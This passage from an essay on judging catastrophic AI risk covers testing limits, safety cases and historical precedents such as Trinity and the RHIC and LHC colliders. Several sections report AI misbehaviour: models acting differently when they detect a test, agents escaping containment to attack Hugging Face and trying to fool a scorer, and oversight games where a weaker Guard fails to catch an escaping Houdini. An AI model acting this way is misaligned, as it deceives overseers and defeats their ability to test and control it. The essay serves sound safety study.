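Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having a new model continue conversations that people began with an older one. But very rare behaviour will hardly ever appear in the sample, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method approaches rare behaviour in stages. It might find the worst tenth of a set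 of prompts, then the worst tenth of variations on those, and so on, so that three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 queries, but the prompts were artificial and the behaviours were only overlong or repetitive answers. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". It is hard to get both realistic queries and good statistics on rare behaviour.

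Even perfectly realistic queries would not be enough if the model recognised a test and behaved differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed up the AISI incident, explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may seem more dangerous than it is if it does things it would otherwise avoid because it thinks its environment is simulated, or safer than it is if it behaves well because it knows researchers are testing its alignment. In more than half of their runs, most of the models in the study considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated, and they often called the same services real at one point and simulated at another.

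*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tries to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked models to distinguish tests from records of the institute's staff using Claude for real programming work. Success shows that a model could behave differently in tests, though not that it does.

These problems are worst for failures that nobody could correct, because a model might wait, like Yudkowsky's patient thief, for a real opportunity to seize power. Testers cannot offer a real opportunity without taking the risk they are trying to measure, and a fake one works only if the model believes it is real. Stronger models will probably be harder to fool. The 3/*n* rule applies only to the situations that testers sample from, so if these never include a real opportunity to take over, no number of trials without a failure can directly show what the model would do with one.

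### From a harmful answer to an irreversible act

Testers can collect thousands of harmful answers because no single answer causes a catastrophe. An AI takeover would probably require many steps, some of them harmless-looking on their own, and its success would depend on people's defences as well as on the model. Nobody can sample takeover attempts 10,000 times, and it is unclear what should count as a near miss.

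The resemblance is closest in cases of misuse. If a single answer could give a doomsday cult the design for a lethal virus, the chance of such an answer over billions of queries is a large part of the risk. The cult would still have to make and release the virus, but a developer could use tail estimates to judge how likely the cult is to obtain the design.

For loss of control, the nearest equivalent is a set of multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions asked whether it would gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, and the researchers varied the standing instructions that told the model what job it was doing. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method lost much of this advantage in the cases where developers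 would need it most, when no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Its average error in those cases was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in more open situations. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together over several days, so no estimate based on isolated answers could have covered what they did as a group.

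### Arguing that a fault is absent

Software does not wear out, so a program with no fault that could cause a particular failure will never fail in that way, however long it runs. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) therefore suggests estimating the probability that a program is free of such faults, which other engineers call its probability of perfection. If that probability is *P*, the chance that the program handles any number of demands without such a failure is at least *P*.

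Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure that it will never fail, engineers could show that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand. Or they could show that it has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults, which would give the same assurance however many demands it faced. For an AI model, a 99 per cent chance of being free of faults would keep the lifetime risk of an irreversible failure to at most 1 per cent, and nobody would need to decide whether to count queries, tasks or copies as demands.

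A high probability of perfection is not reassuring by itself, because a faulty system might fail very soon. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90 per cent chance of being perfect but will otherwise fail on 1 per cent of flights. They propose adding evidence from testing and making the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system fails. If that failure rate is *q*, the chance of getting through *t* more demands after *T* clean ones is

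[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵀ⁺ᵗ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵀ]

and they use whichever *q* makes the answer lowest. Suppose a system starts with a 50 per cent chance of being perfect and runs for a year without failing. Its chance of surviving a second year of equal use is then at least 83 per cent. If it starts at 90 per cent, the figure is at least 97 per cent. Over longer periods the guaranteed chance of survival falls back towards *P*, so for a system meant to last, the original case for perfection still has to carry most of the weight. A single failure reduces *P* to zero.

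A high *P* is hard to justify. Engineers can point to a simple design, a careful development process or a mathematical proof. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they considered no existing problem small and well understood enough. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something important. Their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), found that the tools had improved but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much a proof should raise *P*.

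Large AI models are a poor fit for this approach. They are complex, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a formal specification for "does not disempower humanity". For harmful answers, Angell and colleagues' results rule out perfection in all five models they tested. A believable claim would have to be much narrower, for example that a small piece of containment software has no flaw that lets a model escape. That could be worth proving, but it would not rule out the model persuading a person to release it.

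### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such an argument can succeed when testing falls short, as it did in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Bishop and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence showed the reactor's main safety software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators then licensed the reactor based on its development process and a detailed analysis of the code. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

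Aviation authorities acknowledged that no available method could show that software met the required probability of failure, and asked manufacturers to follow good practice instead. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice gives far less assurance than is needed. In 2011 they thought their basic message still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt in such cases had shifted from the number of tests to whether the simulation and the method of detecting failures could be trusted, and AI testers now face much the same doubt.

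Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes requiring a government project to build human-level AI to present a safety case before each new stage of development, because losing control of an AI could be irreversible. She also notes that there is little scientific consensus on how hard alignment will be, which makes it hard to say what evidence a safety case would need.

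The safety argument for a weak model can be simple, because the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model could cause one, a developer might argue that containment would stop it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a safety case for that test would presumably have relied on a barrier that failed. If a model could defeat any containment, the developer would have to show that it has no inclination to do so, which testing is least informative about. At every stage, the argument might also contain a mistake, and the chance of that can be larger than the calculated risk.

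Work on safety cases for the most capable models is still at an early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) sets out to rethink existing approaches with methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Its worked example covers models that hide their aims and models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and it draws on earlier safety cases that were only theoretical sketches. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models, which customers would need to argue that their own products are safe. It adds that attacks on the means of checking safety can be a source of risk. Most of the July agents aimed to fool the scorer, which is one such means of checking.

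A good safety case for a very powerful AI may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini had argued that every kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which varies between systems and changes as knowledge grows. In 2011 they complained that readers had mistaken this for a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show about software. Barrett and colleagues suggest that even finding out that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI might be useful. It would be most useful where the developer bears the burden of proof, because a regulator could then refuse permission without showing that the AI was dangerous.

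## How were earlier fears of a world-ending accident judged?

Scientists have had to argue before that an experiment would not end the world. Physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether it might burn up the atmosphere, and later physicists asked whether a particle collider might destroy the planet. They could not test this by running the experiment, so they relied on theory and on what had already happened in nature, and then went ahead. Biologists held off instead when they worried about genetically engineered microbes and, more recently, mirror-image bacteria.

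### Burning the atmosphere

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, trace the first of these fears to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, worked through the problem. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

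Emil Konopinski then did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the reasoning in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. It works like a budget:

1. Fusing nuclei release energy and heat the air.
2. Electrons in the hot air lose energy as radiation. Air is transparent, so most of the radiation escapes without heating the air nearby.
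3. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

Where the three physicists had no measurements, they assumed the most dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could have produced those, and at that size another kind of energy loss would have stopped the reaction.

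Bethe (1946) also compared the bomb with stars. A bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements, and even at those temperatures the reactions take millions of years. He admitted that the temperatures inside stars were a matter of theory, so he treated the comparison only as supporting evidence.

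The most famous figure, three in a million, is the least reliable. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Kent (2003) writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Buck reported Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

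Kent could not see how anyone had calculated the probability of disaster attributed to Compton. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and contains no such probability. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In a 1976 letter quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe had already insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. But Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because he did not correct Buck's account.

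If so, the decision was made poorly even though the physics was sound. One of the project's leaders had in mind a limit that nobody outside the project had agreed to, and he apparently compared it with a number that did not come from the analysis. There was also little room to wait for a better number. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on testing on 16 July so that President Truman would know the result when he began negotiations at Potsdam. Germany, whose bomb project the Americans had feared, had already surrendered in May.

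### Colliders and cosmic rays

Shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, members of the public asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how a physicist who tried to calm them drew attention to a different danger, the strangelet. This is a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary atoms lack. A strangelet of the wrong kind might convert any nucleus it touched into more of itself, until it had consumed the Earth.

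Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet disaster at RHIC. Strange matter would have to be stable, and some of its stable forms would need a negative charge, which would attract nuclei. RHIC would have to be able to make such strangelets. They would then have to survive being slowed by ordinary matter, and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Most physicists find the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned from four physicists, called the disasters "firmly excluded" and concluded that there was no reason to delay RHIC.

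The reviewers were reluctant to rely only on theory about matter that nobody has ever seen when the planet's safety was at stake, so they also used an argument based on cosmic rays. These are fast particles from space, and some carry more energy than any collider can produce.

1. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, in collisions that resemble the collider's.
2. If each collision has a probability *q* of making a killer strangelet, then *N* collisions should have made about *qN* of them.
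3. The Moon is still there, so *qN* is unlikely to be much more than 1, and *q* is unlikely to be much more than 1/*N*.
4. RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions in ten years. Multiplying that number by 1/*N* gives an upper limit on the risk.

On the review's most cautious assumptions, the Moon has survived 100,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about 1 in 100,000. This is a test without a failure, but a fairly weak one, as Kent pointed out in a note he added in 2015. If the risk were exactly 1 in 100,000, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. A limit set at the usual 95 per cent confidence would be three times as high.

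Cosmic rays that hit the Moon are also an imperfect guide to colliders, because their debris moves so fast that it may pass through without doing anything, while two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. A team led by Alvaro de Rujula at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common. The team put the risk from ten years of running RHIC below 1 in 50 million.

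CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) extended the argument to neutron stars and white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. If the LHC could make a dangerous black hole, cosmic rays should already have made many, and these stars would have trapped them and been consumed from the inside.

### How small was small enough?

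Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero, but he objected that the physicists presented these limits as reassuring in themselves without asking what limit would be low enough. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million gives an expected loss of 120 deaths (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹). The Brookhaven review's most cautious limit gives 60,000 (10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹).

De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. Kent answered with a thought experiment in which RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that no government would have authorised it, however interesting the physics, and that risk-averse people should think a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. His argument seems right as far as it goes. An upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it, but anyone who offers only the limit as proof of safety must be willing to accept the worst case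 it allows.

Kent found serious mistakes in the reviewers' comments on risk. De Rujula's team wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their own limit of 1 in 500 million per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 per cent. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed such remarks and declined to judge what risk was acceptable. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get fresh authorisation based on the revised case, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

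Some people at the laboratories defended the limits with an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps 1 in a billion per year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing to deaths from natural causes. He argued, by analogy with British rules on nuclear waste, that the acceptable risk should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count.

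He also wanted people to agree on the limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to assess it. The LHC review had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. Rivalry between laboratories provided some independence. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, so de Rujula's team had some reason to find fault. But CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions, and would not have welcomed a precedent for stopping them.

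### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. A report that puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The total is

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change it. *Judicial Review of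 Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the LHC's reviewers spoke of a black-hole risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With a reported figure that low, the total risk depends almost entirely on the possibility of a flaw.

Flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in top journals get. The supernova argument for RHIC took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. In the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, American scientists expected an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT. Their model left out one reaction, and the actual explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons, with fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

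The RHIC case turned out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even in a universe where planets are constantly being destroyed. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They avoided the problem by using the Earth's age. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was 1 in a trillion per year, or about 0.06 expected deaths over ten years. That would pass Kent's test of well under one death, provided the new argument is sound.

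A second safety argument lowers the risk. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The LHC's safety case on black holes had three layers. Theory predicts that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and dense bodies such as the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Kent warned that such layers are not fully independent, since the arguments from astronomy also rest on physical theory. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes a separate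 team whose only job is to find flaws.

The formula's weak point is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculate that with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, this risk would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They admit that nobody has much idea how large the risk is. A physicist could fairly reply that most errors in a safety report do not make a harmless machine dangerous. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but anyone would expect that whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

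Applied to AI, the formula can raise or lower an estimate of risk. A developer's very low estimate becomes less reassuring, and an estimate of 10 per cent hardly changes. But an argument that disaster is nearly certain becomes less alarming after allowing for mistakes. If the risk is 99 per cent when the argument is sound and 10 per cent when it is flawed, a 20 per cent chance of a flaw lowers the total risk to about 81 per cent.

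### Biologists who stopped first

The biologists who paused some genetic engineering in 1974 had much less theory to go on than the physicists. A few years earlier, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of human gut bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg put the experiment off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

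The biologists matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside, and the biologists postponed a few. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as reassuring evidence accumulated. Nobody can tell from the lack of accidents whether the precautions worked or were never needed. But the delay was short, and researchers could use small contained experiments to learn about larger ones.

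Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses which keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it once it had spread. They thought that creating one was at least ten years away.

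They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, could continue. This reverses the burden of proof at RHIC, where critics had to show a reason for delay. Agreeing to the request also meant giving up fairly little, since no company had billions of dollars at stake in mirror bacteria and the most promising applications did not require them.

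### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark urged each AI company to follow what he believed was Compton's example and calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had made a similar calculation and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create political pressure for safety measures.

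Tegmark is also an author of the related paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which studies how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to get past the other, the Guard. In one game the Houdini hides malicious code in a program, and in another it tries to escape from a fictional AI company. They rated the models' general ability on chess's Elo scale and measured how skill at each game rose with general ability.

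They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if people used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, used that one to oversee the next, and so on up to a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard. With the best number of steps, it would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent with the malicious code and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. A judge who guessed would be right half the time in the debating game, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

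A 9.4 per cent success rate is a 90.6 per cent failure rate, which may be where Tegmark's 90 per cent comes from. That failure rate is not the probability of losing control. In the escape game, a third AI narrated the story and decided who had won. It repeatedly invented a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts. Stronger Houdinis also escaped no more often than weaker ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the game is very different from a real escape. They suggest that the method could estimate the Compton constant once researchers apply it to realistic settings.

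They also convert the constant into a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50 per cent. If people face a risk *p* at regular intervals of length *τ*, the half-life is

*t* = *τ* × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a risk of 10 per cent a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50 per cent after about 6.6 years, and at three in a million a year it takes about 231,000 years. Both figures assume that the annual risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others.

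The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because Compton's number illustrates the danger of made-up probabilities. Sources don't even agree on its value. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000 and Horgan as one in three million, a difference of a factor of 90. The physicists took their reassurance from a demonstration that energy losses exceeded gains, not from a probability. If governments required a Compton constant from AI companies now, they would mostly get the judgement of the companies' own staff, expressed as a number. That might still be useful if the companies had to publish their reasoning, because outsiders could then criticise it, as Kent did with the colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have only rough expert judgements to work with, and must use them when they cannot avoid a choice.

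### What AI lacks

| Case | Was there a theory of the hazard? | Who reviewed it? | Had nature run the experiment? | Who could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Yes, from established nuclear physics | The project's own physicists, in secret | Partly, in stars | The project's leaders and the US government |
| RHIC and LHC | Yes, but with speculative parts | Mostly physicists the laboratories chose | Largely, through cosmic rays | The laboratories and the governments funding them |
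| Recombinant DNA | Very little at first | Biologists in the field, with journalists present | Partly, since microbes exchange genes | Individual laboratories and their funders |
| Mirror bacteria | A plausible one, untested | Scientists including some who had hoped to build them | No | Laboratories, funders and governments |
| Superintelligence | None that experts agree on | Mostly the developers, with some outside testers | No | The developers, and governments that pass laws to stop them |

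The lack of a theory is the most serious difference. Konopinski's conclusion could hold even if he was wrong about nearly every detail, because he had one quantity to balance and could assume the worst about everything else. Once an AI model is no longer plainly too weak to take over, nobody knows of a quantity that, by staying below some value, would show that the model could not or would not take over.

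AI has no natural equivalent of the Moon, whose survival under cosmic rays was evidence that particle colliders were safe. Earlier AI models are a poor substitute because none of them could have caused the disaster in question. If evolution offers any comparable case, it is humans becoming more capable than other animals, which was bad for many of those animals.

Estimates of the risk from AI also differ far more widely. The physicists who ran the colliders thought the risk was zero, and their critics argued about whether a limit of 1 in 50 million was low enough. Some of the people building AI are themselves alarmed. Engels and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the risk is negligible, alongside an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and nobody would have switched on RHIC at a risk of 10 per cent.

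Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no, but people who feared CERN's Large Hadron Collider had to go to court. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed their case because she had no jurisdiction over a machine in Europe. CERN could still have kept the collider switched off, and no rival was close to building another. An AI developer that refuses to take a risk cannot be sure that no one else will take it, because several others may be a few months behind.

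## What rule should govern a small chance of ruin?

Kent and de Rujula largely agreed about the physics of the Brookhaven collider but disagreed about whether to multiply a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster by the number of people alive. Better physics would not have settled that disagreement. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding whether to accept a risk of ruin. The rules differ most when the risk is tiny, so it matters a great deal whether the risk from AI is closer to one in a billion or one in ten.

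### Expected value and the size of the future

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated like expected loss but includes the benefits. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk shows how strongly this rule can favour caution. He assumed that the Earth could support at least a billion people at a time for another billion years, which leaves room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶), or 80 if only the eight billion people alive today count.

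Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule even for people who care mostly about the far future, arguing that many other projects have a similar expected value.

Under an expected-value rule, ruin is just a very large loss, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Bankman-Fried used this reasoning to defend betting the whole Earth repeatedly.

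### When the expected loss has no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected harm from a catastrophe sometimes has no finite value. Worse disasters are less likely but do more harm, and if the harm rises fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected harm grows without limit.

Suppose a disaster could cut consumption to a tenth of its present level, a hundredth, a thousandth, and so on, with each step ten times as harmful as the one before. If each step is also 100 times less likely than the one before, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each step is only ten times less likely, it adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

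Weitzman's "dismal theorem" requires two conditions. The first is a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. He argued that ignorance produces a fat tail, because someone with a limited number of observations cannot be sure how widely a quantity varies, and allowing for that doubt makes extreme values more likely. More data shrink the tail but never make it thin. The second condition is that the harm keeps growing as people approach having nothing. If both conditions hold, there is no limit to what people should give up now to have slightly more to live on in a ruined future.

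Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption to represent the end of civilisation. This makes the amount of spending justified finite, but the amount still depends on how bad that end would be. He called his result a "generalized precautionary principle" but did not recommend unlimited spending. He asked whether taking the principle literally would "freeze all progress", and said he didn't know.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem rests on special assumptions. He showed that a fat tail does not produce its result by itself, because the harm must also grow fast enough to outweigh its falling probability. He found the assumption of unlimited harm unrealistic. Under it, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. He preferred to treat near-total loss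 as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

Nordhaus also looked at falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The distribution had a fat tail, but the theorem would hold only if people's aversion to risk were at least 4 on a standard scale, and Weitzman had used 2. This is decent evidence about economic collapse but poor evidence about extinction, because the data include only disasters that the country survived.

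Nordhaus's most useful contribution is a test for when tails matter. Suppose a planner is deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. The planner first considers only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then adds once-a-millennium earthquakes, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, there is a best policy, though including rare earthquakes may have changed it a lot. If the distance keeps growing, no best policy exists. Nordhaus knew of no proven case where it keeps growing, but he still wanted analysts to pay attention to extreme events, such as "robotic enslavement".

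The argument about AI does not depend on the dismal theorem. If only present lives count, the loss from extinction is limited to everyone now alive, so a 1 per cent risk has a finite expected loss of 80 million deaths. Weitzman (2011) said that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its particular form, and one of those ideas also applies to AI. Experience teaches people about the middle of a distribution but very little about its tail. An analyst who leaves out a catastrophe because its probability is imprecise has in effect set that probability to zero.

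### Putting the worst case first

Precautionary rules focus more on the worst outcome than on the average. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further, calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

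The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a critic of the stronger version. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, called the mild version sensible, and he later proposed two narrower rules of his own. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. His other rule calls for special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three grounds for it:

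- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.
- Nobody may be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes.

The first two grounds correct for mistakes in calculation and failures in politics, so Sunstein's rule stays fairly close to expected value. Maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, departs further from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why hardly anyone accepts maximin as a general rule. If one option will score either 7 or 6 and another either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of scoring 15.

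The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006 for a limited set of cases. He adapted four conditions from John Rawls:

1. People cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

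Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, that the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the wide disagreement among AI experts suggests that the first, a lack of reliable probabilities, holds too. The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious, is much harder to meet. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the benefits powerful AI could bring. An advocate of waiting who relies on Gardiner has to argue that such gains matter little next to survival, or that people could have most of them later.

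Precautionary rules can also conflict. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that a chemical might save, but the chemical would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. If the chemical fails, the lake will die and the animals will still be harmed. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone to avoid that outcome. Under minimax regret, they should add the chemical, because failing to save a lake they could have saved would be the worse mistake in hindsight. The paper *There is no core to precaution* replies to Gardiner that no single formula can capture what people mean by precaution.

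### Refusing ruin outright

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors propose the strictest rule, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They leave most risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including nuclear accidents, whose harm is comparatively limited and well understood. But if an action could cause harm that spreads through a connected system and permanently destroys all of it, they would reject the action whatever its benefits, unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

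"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) argues that total destruction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. The paper adds that evidence of ruin always comes too late, so a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. AI that can copy itself across the world's computers would presumably count as a systemic risk, meaning one whose harm can spread rather than stay local.

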